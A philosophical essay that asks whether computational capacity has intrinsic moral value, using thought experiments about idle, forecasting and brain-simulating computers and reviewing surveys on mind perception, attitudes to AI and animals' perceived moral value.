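# Does computational capacity matter morally in itself?

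## What it would mean for computation to matter in itself

Whether computation matters morally in itself is a question for both ethics and the philosophy of mind. Many people hold that pain, pleasure or conscious life matters for its own sake, and deny that a system's power to process information does. But brains process information too, and some of that processing may make up the pains and pleasures that people care about. Whether the denial is correct therefore depends largely on what "computation" covers and on the sense in which it is said not to matter.

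Imagine three computers with identical processors and memory. The first is switched on but runs no programs, not even the background tasks that a real idle computer would run. The second runs at full capacity, forecasting tomorrow's weather. The third also runs at full capacity, simulating a human brain in such detail that the simulation is conscious, and it currently has a toothache. We assume here that a simulated brain could be conscious, which is contentious.

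The idle machine, the forecaster and the brain simulator have exactly the same computing power, but what is good or bad in each seems to differ. It is hard to find anything good or bad in the idle machine, except perhaps the money spent on it. The forecaster is useful because its output may keep a fishing boat in harbour. The brain simulator has a toothache in it, which most people would call bad whether or not anyone outside ever hears of it.

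### Capacity, activity and organisation

A computation is a physical process whose states and transitions follow the steps of a formal procedure. The procedure is mathematical, such as an algorithm or a Turing machine, which is an idealised device for manipulating symbols. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement, or carry out, a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces one view, the "simple mapping account", to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On this account, a system computes whenever its physical states can be paired with the states of the procedure so that one sequence mirrors the other. A rock warming in the sun would implement a simple switching circuit, because four of its successive temperatures can be paired with the circuit's states 0, 1, 0 and 1.

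The philosopher David Chalmers gives a stricter account in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012). A formal machine has rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that in internal state S, given input I, it moves to state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements that machine if there is a mapping f from its own states, inputs and outputs to the formal ones that meets a condition for every rule. Whenever the system is in a state s with f(s) = S and receives an input i with f(i) = I, this must reliably cause it to enter a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and produce an output o′ with f(o′) = O′. The rock fails under the pairing above because one temperature does not cause the next. The sun warms the rock, and by evening it is cooling. For complex procedures, Chalmers also requires that separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the formal state.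 If that state has 1,000 components with 10 possible values each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the system must be set up to make the right transition from every one of them, including those it never enters.

On this account, every physical system implements some trivial computation, but very few implement any given complex one. One machine can implement many computations at once, as Chalmers's desktop computer did when it ran a text editor and a clock program. A thing does not compute merely because a computer can model it, so a computer's weather forecast does not show that the atmosphere computes.

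Computational capacity is how much computation a system could perform in a given time, whether or not it does. All three machines have the same capacity. They differ in activity, meaning the operations they actually perform. The idle machine performs none, while the forecaster and the brain simulator perform equally many. The forecaster and the brain simulator differ in organisation, meaning which operations follow which and which states depend on which others. People may mean any of these by "computing power".

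In practice, a computer's capacity is easy to separate from what it computes. Turing showed that a universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can, given the right instructions. An ordinary computer is such a machine within the limits of its time and memory. An engineer could therefore swap the two programs, along with their data. The toothache would then be in the other computer, but tests of speed and memory would show no change in either one.

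The usual measures are not interchangeable either. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, used floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which a machine performs arithmetic steps, to estimate what it would take to match the human brain. In the summary on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. A machine with that rating performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day if it runs constantly and none if it stands idle, so the rating measures capacity. Bits measure how much a memory can hold. A memory of n bits can take 2ⁿ different patterns, and a disk in a drawer keeps its bits without performing any operations. A neuron count leaves out how often the neurons fire and whether they do different work. The essayist Brian Tomasik, in *Which Computations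 Do I Care About?*, describes a big brain that uses many neurons to transmit the signal that a small brain transmits with one. None of these measures describes how a system is organised, and converting one into another requires assumptions about how the particular device works.

### Value in itself and value through something else

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be met, perhaps because this pleases them. If we keep asking why each answer is good, we eventually reach something that is just good, and that thing has intrinsic value. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test, which is to imagine the thing existing in complete isolation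 and ask whether its existence would still be good. For the forecaster, that means imagining a computer alone in an otherwise empty universe, calculating the weather of a planet that does not exist.

Derivative value is the value a thing has only because of something else that it causes or realises. The familiar kind is instrumental value, the value of a means. For example, a forecast leads to a warning that keeps a boat in harbour and saves its crew from drowning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earlier links in such a chain contribute no value of their own to the world. If a barometer had given the same warning, the world would have been no worse without the forecaster's work.

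Even the idle machine can have derivative value. The same entry describes someone who lends a house to a struggling artist for a year. The loan may be good because of the opportunity it gives him, even if he squanders it. Spare computing capacity may be good in the same way, because it would be available if a hurricane formed.

A thing can also matter through something else without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) separates instrumental values, which lead causally to intrinsic values, from constitutive values, which amount to them. The gift of a latte may cause pleasure, whereas feeling the pleasure may constitute being happy and not cause it. The brain simulator is a case of the constitutive kind. Its computing does not bring about a toothache as the forecaster's computing brings about a warning, as a later and separate event. On the assumption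 of the example the computing makes up the toothache, as activity in a living brain may make up a pain. This relation is realisation. The computing then matters, and matters a good deal, but it does so because of the pain. (If the pain simply is the computation, this way of dividing things comes under strain.)

Philosophers use these terms differently. Some reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and call value for its own sake "final". In *From an Axiological Standpoint*, Tucker examines three accounts of final value: as non-instrumental value, as the value a thing has as an end, and as non-derivative value. The choice among them matters for computation. The brain simulator's computing is not a means to the toothache, so in a narrow sense the computing's badness is non-instrumental. But that badness still derives from the badness of the toothache,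 so anyone who thinks that computation matters in itself has to claim more than that its value is non-instrumental.

### Experience and moral status

An experience is a state there is something it is like to be in, such as seeing red or having a toothache. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Lee (2018), in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, gives the pleasure of eating sushi as a positive example and the pain of a stomach ache as a negative one. Valence is different from value, which is how good or bad it is that the experience occurs, although Lee assumes, as most people would, that the two go together.

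A being has moral status if it counts in moral decisions for its own sake. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, describes the standard view that humans and dogs have moral status and cups do not. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, give the example of a wheelchair, which may matter because of the large part it plays in its user's life, but only derivatively. The forecaster seems much like the wheelchair. Moral status also differs from intrinsic value. Butlin and Lappas allow that a landscape or a work of art may matter in its own right although it has no interests. So even if computing power had intrinsic value, it would not follow that anybody could wrong an idle computer.

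Moral weight is how much a being's interests or welfare count compared with another's. Two beings may both have moral status but differ in moral weight. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a research agenda for philosophers, includes the open question of whether honey bees, if they have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, have only a fraction of the range of intensity that humans have. The answer would bear on how much a bee's welfare counts.

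Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for experience. Butlin and Lappas define a stronger view, computational functionalism, as the claim that the right computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They describe it as mainstream in the philosophy of mind, though not the consensus. Whether a computation is the right one depends on how it is organised. A computationalist therefore need not think that a fast enough machine feels something whatever program it runs, and can hold that the brain simulator is in pain while the forecaster feels nothing. Computationalism is about where experiences occur, not what has value, so a computationalist can believe that only experiences matter or that many other things do too.

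### Two theses

The claim that many people reject, and the claim that they often put in its place, can now take an exact form.

*The capacity thesis*: computational capacity, or its exercise, has intrinsic value.

*The experience-only thesis*: computation matters morally only through the experiences it realises or affects.

The "or" in the capacity thesis allows two versions. If capacity itself has intrinsic value, all three machines have some, in equal amounts. If only the exercise of capacity has intrinsic value, the idle machine has none, and the forecaster has as much as the brain simulator. Someone who holds either version can still count the toothache as a further bad thing on other grounds. The thesis also doesn't specify how much value there is. Someone could accept it and think a year of a data centre's work is worth less than one small pleasure, as long as they thought the work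 was worth something for its own sake. Which things have this value depends on the theory of implementation, since on the simple mapping account the warming rock is exercising a little capacity too.

The philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of intrinsic goods, one of the most comprehensive on record, includes life, consciousness and activity, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, but not computing power. This omission does little to settle whether computing power has intrinsic value, because the list also doesn't explicitly include wildernesses or animal species, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the view that such things have intrinsic value is gaining ground.

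The experience-only thesis allows computation to matter in more than one way. The brain simulator's computation matters because it realises pain, and the forecaster's matters because it affects experiences elsewhere, including by sparing the crew the terror they would have felt had they not stayed ashore. Someone who thinks no computer could be conscious can accept the thesis as readily as a computationalist can, but will conclude that computers matter only through their effects on people and animals. The thesis also leaves open whether an experience must have valence to count.

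The two theses cannot both be true, because a thing with intrinsic value does not matter only through something else. But both can be false, so refuting the capacity thesis would not establish the experience-only thesis. Some philosophers hold that certain desires, or certain forms of agency, give a being moral standing even if it has no capacity for consciousness. The Global Priorities Institute notes that if a thin kind of desire is enough, some existing AI systems may already have moral standing. On such a view, a machine's speed would not give it moral standing, but it might still matter because it had desires, even if it had no experiences. Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that moral status requires consciousness, but he grants that intelligence, rationality or agency might arguably confer some moral status without it.

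Life may also matter in itself. On a common view of environmental value, which Chalmers also mentions, trees matter to some degree in their own right although they are not conscious. Suppose the forecaster predicts a lightning storm, and rangers use the forecast to save an ancient wood in a valley that no person or animal will ever visit. If the trees matter for their own sake, the computing mattered because it helped save them, not because of anyone's experience, and it had no value of its own.

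Moving from rejecting the capacity thesis to accepting the experience-only thesis therefore requires a further premise that rules out desire, agency, life and anything else that might be good without experience. What Lee calls value experientialism, the view that all value is grounded in consciousness, would supply that premise. Lee distinguishes this view from the claim that consciousness is itself valuable. Someone can hold that nothing matters without experience and still think that an experience with nothing good or bad about it, such as a glimpse of a grey wall, has no value.

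## The argument that computation without experience is worthless

People who reject the capacity thesis often have machines like the forecaster in mind. It performs an enormous number of operations, yet there seems to be nothing in it to be glad or sorry about. Their reasoning amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some systems compute a great deal without having any experiences.
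2. Nothing in these systems is good or bad for its own sake.
3. If computational capacity or its exercise had intrinsic value, something in these systems would be good or bad for its own sake.
4. Therefore, neither computational capacity nor its exercise has intrinsic value.

The conclusion follows from the premises. By premise 1, there are systems like the forecaster. If the capacity thesis were true, the forecaster would contain something of value by premise 3, but premise 2 rules that out.

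Premise 3 relies on a point from *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). If one instance of a thing is good in itself, every instance is. Means are different, because a thing with good effects in some circumstances may have bad effects in others. A single clear case of worthless computing would therefore refute the capacity thesis.

The premises also needn't cover every machine that lacks experience. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness*, imagines household robots that set their own goals although there is "nobody home". He thinks we would feel no more pressure to treat them as ends in themselves than with today's robot vacuum cleaners. Philosophers who think that desires or agency matter without experience would disagree. But a defender of the argument can leave the robots out and rely on the forecaster, which has no goals of its own.

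### Cases in pairs

The usual way to support premise 2 is to compare two cases that differ in only one respect. The forecaster and the brain simulator are such a pair. The toothache makes things worse in one of them, so the amount of computing can't be all that matters.

But this comparison doesn't refute the capacity thesis. Suppose a day's computing at full capacity has intrinsic value v and the toothache has badness p. The forecaster's day then has value v and the brain simulator's has value v − p. The difference is p whether or not v is zero.

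To find out whether computational capacity matters in itself, we have to hold experience fixed and vary the computing. Suppose a computer simulates a brain that feels a toothache. Adding a second rack of processors that nobody ever turns on would double the total capacity without changing the pain. It is hard to believe that this would make the situation better or worse. Now suppose the second rack is turned on and multiplies random numbers, overwriting each product with the next. If using capacity had intrinsic value, these calculations would have it, but they don't seem to improve the situation any more than the unused processors did.

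Living bodies provide similar cases. Tomasik points out that the body manages blood sugar, releases hormones and repairs cells without our being aware of how, and that most of what the brain does is unconscious too. He asks what would happen if someone replaced the brain's method of classifying objects with a different algorithm, or sent the work to a computing cluster in the next city. As long as the same signals reached the conscious mind quickly enough, the person would notice no difference. Suppose a woman's brain is changed in this way, and the new algorithm takes a thousand times as many steps to recognise a teapot. The teapot looks the same to her, and the extra computation does not seem to have any value in itself.

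Tomasik concludes that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter to the person. That is weaker than premise 2, because something can fail to matter to a person and still be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a villain whose health is good for him, though we might think it intrinsically bad that he is healthy. In the same way, the extra arithmetic might do nothing for the woman and still make the world slightly better, so we have to consider the computing apart from anyone it might benefit.

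### Moore's isolation test

Moore's test requires us to imagine a thing existing alone, which removes considerations that could distract us from whether it is valuable in itself. For example, discarded calculations look bad because somebody pays for the electricity they use, and unused processors look good because their owner may need them tomorrow.

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore says that the test keeps us from supposing that something is good in itself because we can't do without it. He thought that people who describe utopias make this mistake about freedom. Moore held that freedom has no value in itself, even if nothing very good can exist in this world without it. We could easily make the same mistake about computing power, since hospitals and power grids depend on it.

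In a thought experiment, one universe contains only the forecaster, running, and another contains only the same machine, idle. Nobody built either machine, nobody pays for the power, and nobody will ever read a forecast. If running has intrinsic value, the universe with the running machine is better, but it probably doesn't seem better to most people.

A computation can't exist alone, because it needs a machine and a source of energy. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm eventually adopted a version of the test that avoids this problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we ask what attitude would be fitting towards a state of affairs, without reference to its circumstances or consequences. For computation, we would ask whether it is fitting to be glad, for its own sake, that a machine is multiplying numbers.

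Some people may still prefer the universe with the busy machine, since it is more interesting to think about. Lee warns against treating such preferences as judgements of value. He compares a world full of light with a completely dark one. Many people would prefer the lit world, but few would claim that light is intrinsically valuable. Likewise, a preference for the busy machine may not show that computation is intrinsically valuable.

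### Whether any complex computation lacks experience

Some people would reject premise 1. Panpsychists hold that experience is present throughout nature, and others suspect that any sufficiently complex processing involves a little experience. On either view, the forecaster may feel something, however faint, and a universe that contains the forecaster is not without experience.

The best reply is that the argument only requires that we can suppose the forecaster lacks experience, whether or not it does. Lee points out that we can ask what would follow morally if lobsters were conscious and if they weren't, even though one of these may be metaphysically impossible. A panpsychist can likewise ask what would be good about the forecaster if, contrary to her theory, it felt nothing. If she answers "nothing", she agrees that any value the forecaster has comes from its experience and not from its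 computing in itself.

Many panpsychists can also accept the argument from the second rack of processors. If all matter has experience, the rack has it even when switched off, and turning the rack on may not add any. Someone who thinks that every additional operation brings additional experience can't reply this way, because on her view no two cases differ in computation but not in experience. She can only imagine the computation without the experience, which is harder to make sense of if experience simply is a kind of computation.

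### No value or very little

Even if the isolated forecaster seems worthless, it might have a very small value that we fail to notice, and that would be enough to make premise 2 false.

Moore's view of beauty shows how easily this could happen. He thought a beautiful object has some intrinsic value even if nobody sees it, but a value "so small as to be negligible" compared with that of being conscious of beauty. He admitted people commonly think such an object has no value at all. If careful people can disagree about whether an unseen beautiful object has slight value or none, they could also be wrong about the forecaster.

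Lee discusses the same difficulty about consciousness. On what he calls the minimal positive view, consciousness has intrinsic value, but so little that the faintest and briefest pain outweighs it. He advises people drawn to this view to be especially careful, because the weaker an intuition is, the easier it is to mistake a preference for a judgement of value. He also reports that people disagreed about his cases. Some thought it obvious that consciousness in itself is neutral, others found it more intuitive that it is good, and others couldn't decide.

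It may help to weigh computing against pain, as Lee does with consciousness. He increases the pain in one world until that world seems exactly as good as a world without consciousness. We can instead keep the pain fixed and increase the computing. In one world, N forecasters run for a day for nobody's benefit, and one creature has a toothache all day. In the other, the forecasters are idle and the creature is free of pain. Let e be the value of one operation, as a fraction of the badness of the day's toothache. If each forecaster performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations in the day, the two worlds are equally good when

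N × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ × e = 1.

Even if e is only 10⁻³⁰, N is about 11.6 billion. Anyone who thinks that operations have this much value, and that their values add up, must accept that 12 billion pointless forecasters outweigh the toothache. I suspect most people would find this very hard to accept, and making e smaller only makes N larger.

One reply is that the values don't simply add up. As the number of operations grows, their total value might approach a ceiling that is lower than the badness of the slightest pain. Lee mentions such a ceiling for views on which the value of consciousness grows with its quantity. Another reply is that 12 billion forecasters do outweigh a toothache, and that we find this counterintuitive because we have a poor grasp of large numbers. The weighing test therefore gives a good reason to doubt that computing could ever outweigh pain, but it doesn't prove that computing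 has no value at all. If the ceiling is low enough, that value would matter only when choosing between worlds that are otherwise almost equally good.

Someone who believes in a tiny value also has to say whether it is positive or negative. Lee raises this problem for consciousness by imagining a philosopher in Hell, where everyone's life is endless pain and failure. This philosopher might conclude that consciousness is intrinsically bad, and it isn't clear why our more positive conclusion is better justified. We have even less evidence in the case of the isolated forecaster. Nothing about it suggests that its operations are slightly good rather than slightly bad, and the simplest explanation is that they are neither.

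### Valuable kinds and valuable wholes

A critic of premise 3 might point out that the forecaster is only one sort of computer. If a simulated brain can feel pleasure, then some computations constitute pleasures, so computation may seem to have intrinsic value in some cases, even if not in the forecaster.

But a kind of thing doesn't have intrinsic value merely because some members of the kind do. Kriegel explains this by supposing that fish and birds are valuable and all other animals are not. Being an animal would then have no value as such. Lee adds that if a few good instances were enough, existence would be intrinsically valuable, since pleasures exist. Consciousness would be intrinsically bad as well as good, since some conscious beings are in agony. Computation would also be intrinsically both good and bad, because the same machine could make up a pleasure at one time and a toothache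 at another. If computing is good in one program and bad in another, the difference comes from something about the particular program rather than from computing power as such.

A subtler objection relies on what Moore calls organic unities, which are wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, introduces the idea by asking how the value of a life relates to the value of its days. Moore warns against assuming the simplest answer, that we add up the value of the days. In his own example, the consciousness of a beautiful object has great value, he thinks, although the object has little or no value by itself and plain consciousness of an indifferent object may not have much either.

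Computation might contribute to such a whole. Suppose a mathematician enjoys working through a proof. To use invented numbers, the enjoyment alone might be worth 2, the reasoning alone 0, as in a machine that proves theorems and feels nothing, and the two together 10. The reasoning would then have no value in isolation, but removing it would make the whole worth 8 less. Moore himself calls it an error to infer that, because one part of a whole has no intrinsic value, all the value must lie in the other parts.

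Moore also provides the best reply. He holds that a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it, so if it had none by itself, it has none as a part. A whole can still have a property that its parts lack, as two stones are two in number although neither stone is. The additional 8 units therefore belong to the whole morning's work, and the reasoning has no value of its own. The reasoning is still more than a means to the enjoyable proof, because a good thing could in principle exist without the means to it, but enjoyable reasoning could not exist without reasoning. But the capacity thesis is that computing itself has value, and the mathematician's case does not support that.

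The argument's conclusion therefore still stands, but it shows less than one might expect. Computation could have no intrinsic value and still affect the total amount of intrinsic value by being part of valuable wholes. Moore even thinks that a whole with great value may consist entirely of things that are neither good nor bad. If so, an elaborate unfeeling system might be valuable even though none of its operations is. The forecaster is also a whole, and it seems worthless, but we would have to consider other unfeeling systems one by one. This possibility is a bigger problem for the experience-only thesis than for the argument. Organic unities may not exist, however, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle.

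### Value that depends on conditions

In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Korsgaard (2012) argues that philosophers had often confused intrinsic value, in the narrow sense of value that depends on a thing's internal properties, with final value, which a thing has when it is good for its own sake. Once we separate the two, it seems possible for a thing to have final value because of its relations to other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) discuss a dress that is valuable because it belonged to Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to her. They reply that the wish for a connection may explain why her admirers value the dress, but it doesn't follow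 that the admirers value it as useful.

If these examples are sound, the isolation test can miss some of the value that things have for their own sake. If the dress were alone in a universe where Diana never lived, it would be just a dress. A computer could have value of this kind too. Suppose a museum owns the machine that produced the first storm warning to save a ship. Visitors might value the machine for its own sake because of its history, not its speed. A replica a million times faster would be no substitute, and the original would still be precious if it no longer worked. So the example doesn't show that computational capacity has value.

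The examples are also open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all value for a thing's own sake may rest on intrinsic properties after all, depending on what sort of thing can have such value. Perhaps the valuable thing is the fact that Lincoln signed the Proclamation with this pen, rather than the pen itself, and the signing is part of that fact.

A more serious possibility is that computing is good for its own sake only when it takes place in a conscious being. Jonathan Dancy's distinction between two kinds of features, described by Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, would make sense of this. Some features make a thing valuable, while others, which may belong to other things, only enable the first kind to make it valuable. If experience is an enabling feature, the computing in a person's head could be good for its own sake even though the same amount of computing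 in the forecaster is not. Premise 3 would then be false.

The woman with the teapot is conscious, so she satisfies the condition. Her new algorithm performs a thousand times as many operations as the old one, but the extra operations don't seem to make anything better. We can therefore repair premise 3 by replacing the forecaster with the unnoticed computing in a conscious person. The repair doesn't cover computing that changes what she experiences, such as reasoning that she consciously follows, because we can't vary that computing while holding her experience fixed. Somebody could still insist that such computing has value for its own sake, but that would be a claim about conscious thought, and it wouldn't imply that processing power in general has value.

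Some philosophers think that things have value because people want them, and computer enthusiasts sometimes admire raw speed for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that value that comes from people's attitudes could still depend only on a thing's internal features. They compare it to chess, where people invented the rules but the legality of a move depends on the position on the board. On such a theory, our attitudes might even give value to a computer in a universe without people. Premise 2 would then depend partly on what people actually want for its own sake. If most people are indifferent to the second rack of processors apart from its uses, the enthusiasts' taste is unusual, and a defender of the theory would have to explain why it should settle the matter.

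### The sleeper and the idle computer

A person in dreamless sleep has no experiences, but few people think she loses her moral status while she sleeps. She still has the capacity to feel, think and want things. If her capacities matter even when unused, one can ask why an idle computer's don't.

One answer is that the sleeper's capacities matter because of what they are capacities for. Her stomach also has unused capacities at night, and they don't give her moral status. Lee imagines a creature that is alone in its universe and spends its whole existence in dreamless sleep. He doubts that the universe would be better even if the creature had a faint experience of brightness instead. If we add that the sleeping creature could in principle wake up but never will, it is still hard to find anything good in its universe. We might have a reason to wake it if we could, but the reason would be the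 life it would then have.

Theories of welfare differ about what the sleeper has at stake. If good experiences make a life go well, killing her would deprive her of future ones. If satisfying desires makes a life go well, she still has desires while she sleeps, and somebody could frustrate them. Kriegel describes a similar division over patients in a vegetative state who show signs of consciousness. Kahane and Savulescu argue against keeping such patients alive because their inability to communicate probably makes them unbearably lonely, while Levy and Savulescu appeal to the patients' interests and the hope of satisfying them. Whichever theory is right, the sleeper has a past and things she wants to do, whereas the idle computer has no desires to frustrate and contains nobody who would be deprived of anything if it never ran again.

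It also matters how close a system is to having experiences. A sleeping Portuguese speaker can already speak Portuguese, whereas a newborn baby could only learn to. The sleeper's brain is already organised as a mind, and a loud noise is enough to make it start having experiences. A blank general-purpose computer is much further from having them, because someone would first have to supply a program and the data of a particular brain. On a computationalist view, the computer would lack the organisation that matters until then.

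Potential this remote is too common to give anything moral status. Flour could become part of a person if a pregnant woman ate bread made from it. A large enough general-purpose computer could run an immense number of different minds, some happy and some in torment, though perhaps only one at a time. If the potential to run a mind gave a computer that mind's moral status, an idle computer would have the status of all these minds at once, and no one could respect all their conflicting wishes. The sleeper's potential is different because she will wake up as the same person she was before.

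If a simulated brain can be conscious, even an idle computer can contain a person. Suppose an engineer pauses the brain simulator in the middle of the toothache and saves its state in memory. The machine now performs no more operations than the blank one, but the simulated person is in much the same position as a patient under anaesthetic, and erasing the memory might kill her. Installing processors that are ten times faster before restarting the simulation would not change her moral status. If the engineer moves the saved state to another machine and scraps the old one, she can apparently carry on from where she stopped, although some philosophers would say that the person who wakes up is a copy. We have a reason to be careful with the paused machine because it stores her mind, however fast its processors are.

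The moral standing of a complete brain simulation that nobody has ever run is less clear. It has the organisation of a mind but no past experiences, and we might doubt whether there is anyone yet for it to matter to. Lee quotes the philosopher Neil Levy as saying that, on a widely held view, a conscious fetus has greater moral value than one that is not yet conscious. People who disagree about the standing of a fetus before it becomes conscious would probably disagree about the simulation too.

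## Where the reluctance comes from and whether it can be trusted

The case against the capacity thesis depends heavily on our intuitions about the paired cases. When the second rack of processors starts multiplying random numbers, nothing seems to get better or worse. But even a widespread intuition can have an unreliable source. If people would have been indifferent to the second rack even if its work were valuable, their indifference is poor evidence that the work is worthless.

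### How people perceive minds

Psychologists have some evidence about what makes people care about one thing more than another. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling.

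In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single question, using a five-point scale. Eighteen surveys were about mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. Six called for personal judgements, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, who were about 30 years old on average and mostly white, female and Christian.

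Gray and colleagues then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across characters, and found two groups that explained 97% of the variation. They called one Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and the other Agency, which included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Respondents thought God had a lot of Agency but little Experience.

Respondents' reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with its Experience (1 would be a perfect correlation) but only 0.26 with its Agency. The pattern reversed when they judged which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, with correlations of 0.82 for Agency and 0.22 for Experience. Memory, planning and thought are the items on the list closest to processing power, so people seem to pay more attention to feeling than to processing when deciding what they would hate to harm.

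This evidence has limits. The correlations rest on only 13 characters, and a question about which one would be "more painful for you to harm" may partly measure affection. Gray and colleagues introduced the dog, for example, as "a beloved member of the Graham family". Agency was also related to concern, since both Agency and Experience correlated with which character respondents would save from destruction or make happy. And Experience in this study isn't quite the same as phenomenal consciousness. When respondents judged which character was more capable of having experiences and being aware of things, their answers loaded almost equally on Experience (0.71) and Agency (0.69).

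### Thinking machines and feeling machines

A baby and God differ in many ways, so experimenters can control the differences better by describing imaginary machines. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Autonomy and sentience each increased people's moral consideration for AI, but sentience increased it more.

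People who read that an AI was autonomous also thought it more sentient, and reading that it was sentient had an even larger effect on how autonomous it seemed. Some of the concern for the autonomous AI may therefore have come from people suspecting that it had feelings.

Autonomy is different from computing power, however, since even a slow machine can run itself. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, came closer to testing computing power. They showed 1,163 people in the United States pairs of artificial beings and asked which it would be more morally wrong to harm. The beings varied in 11 features, including the complexity of the program that decided their behaviour and how far they used intelligence to achieve goals. All 11 features made harm seem worse. The largest effects came from having a human-like body and from behaving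 well towards others, for example by recognising their emotions and cooperating.

This result suggests that ordinary people give processing some weight, because a more complex program did affect participants' choices. But participants had to choose one being from each pair, so even a feature they considered almost irrelevant could break a tie. The researchers also described the features in terms of behaviour and left participants free to infer feelings from them, so those who spared the more complex being may have done so because they thought it more likely to suffer. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to convince participants that neither being felt anything and then vary only the complexity.

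The earlier studies that Ladak, Harris and Anthis review reached different conclusions about whether intelligence affects people's moral concern. Lee and colleagues found that people gave robots more moral consideration if the robots could feel, but the ability to think and reflect made no difference. Yet Sytsma and Machery found that people thought it worse to harm extraterrestrials if they were more intelligent, and Piazza and Loughnan found that intelligence mattered to people's concern for animals.

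Attitudes to existing AI systems are limited evidence of whether people think a powerful mind matters morally. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Loughnan and colleagues (2025) had 975 people rate 26 entities. On average, participants rated AI systems as having more agency than inanimate objects but less than ants, and as having little capacity to feel. People who think a chatbot plans and acts less than an ant does can deny it moral standing without denying that a powerful mind would matter.

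On this evidence, people are probably indifferent to the forecaster mainly because they believe it feels nothing. That explains the intuition without discrediting it, since people are right to look for feelings if only experiences matter. But they would give the same answers if they looked for feelings merely out of habit and so overlooked other kinds of value.

### Neurons and the value of animals

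People's judgements about animals seem to fit less well with the claim that processing power doesn't matter. In 2019 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, asked Tumblr users about how many chickens, cows and other animals "are equal in moral value to one adult human". He wanted answers only from people who thought that animals had moral value that could in principle be compared with a human's. Fifty people replied, 21 of them vegetarians. In *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), he compared their median answers with the number of neurons in each species' cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. About 53 cows have as many cortical neurons as one human, and the median answer for cows was 50.

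A commenter called Tibbar tried to replicate the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money. Tibbar paid three cents a survey and got 263 responses, with a median of only 3 cows to a human. In *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*, Alexander then partly withdrew his claim. He suspected that some of the paid respondents had entered the same number for every animal to finish quickly, but he acknowledged that his own respondents were unusual, since four in five knew of moral arguments for eating beef instead of chicken.

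The research organisation Rethink Priorities then collected 526 responses on the same site, nearly all from Americans, and later published them in *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*. It changed the wording from "About how many" to "What number of" because some people in its pilot had answered "none". They apparently meant that no number of animals would be enough, but "none" literally means zero, which would make the animals infinitely more valuable than a human. Respondents could also write "NO NUMBER" if they thought no quantity of an animal could equal a person.

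The table gives the number of animals that equal one human by each measure.

| Animal | Cortical neurons | Slate Star Codex, median | Tibbar, median | Rethink Priorities, refusals included | Rethink Priorities, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 25 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
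| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The neuron figures are rough. Lobsters have no cerebral cortex, so their figure is probably based on their total number of neurons, and Alexander estimated the figure for cows from other ruminants.

The last two columns largely explain why the first two surveys disagreed. Alexander had told respondents that they could leave a question blank or enter 99999, which he would count as "basically infinity". Tibbar hadn't offered this option. When Rethink Priorities counted refusals as infinitely large numbers, its medians were close to Alexander's, and when it left them out, they were close to Tibbar's. Alexander accepted this explanation in *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number*. So the match between 50 cows and 53 depends partly on how one treats refusals.

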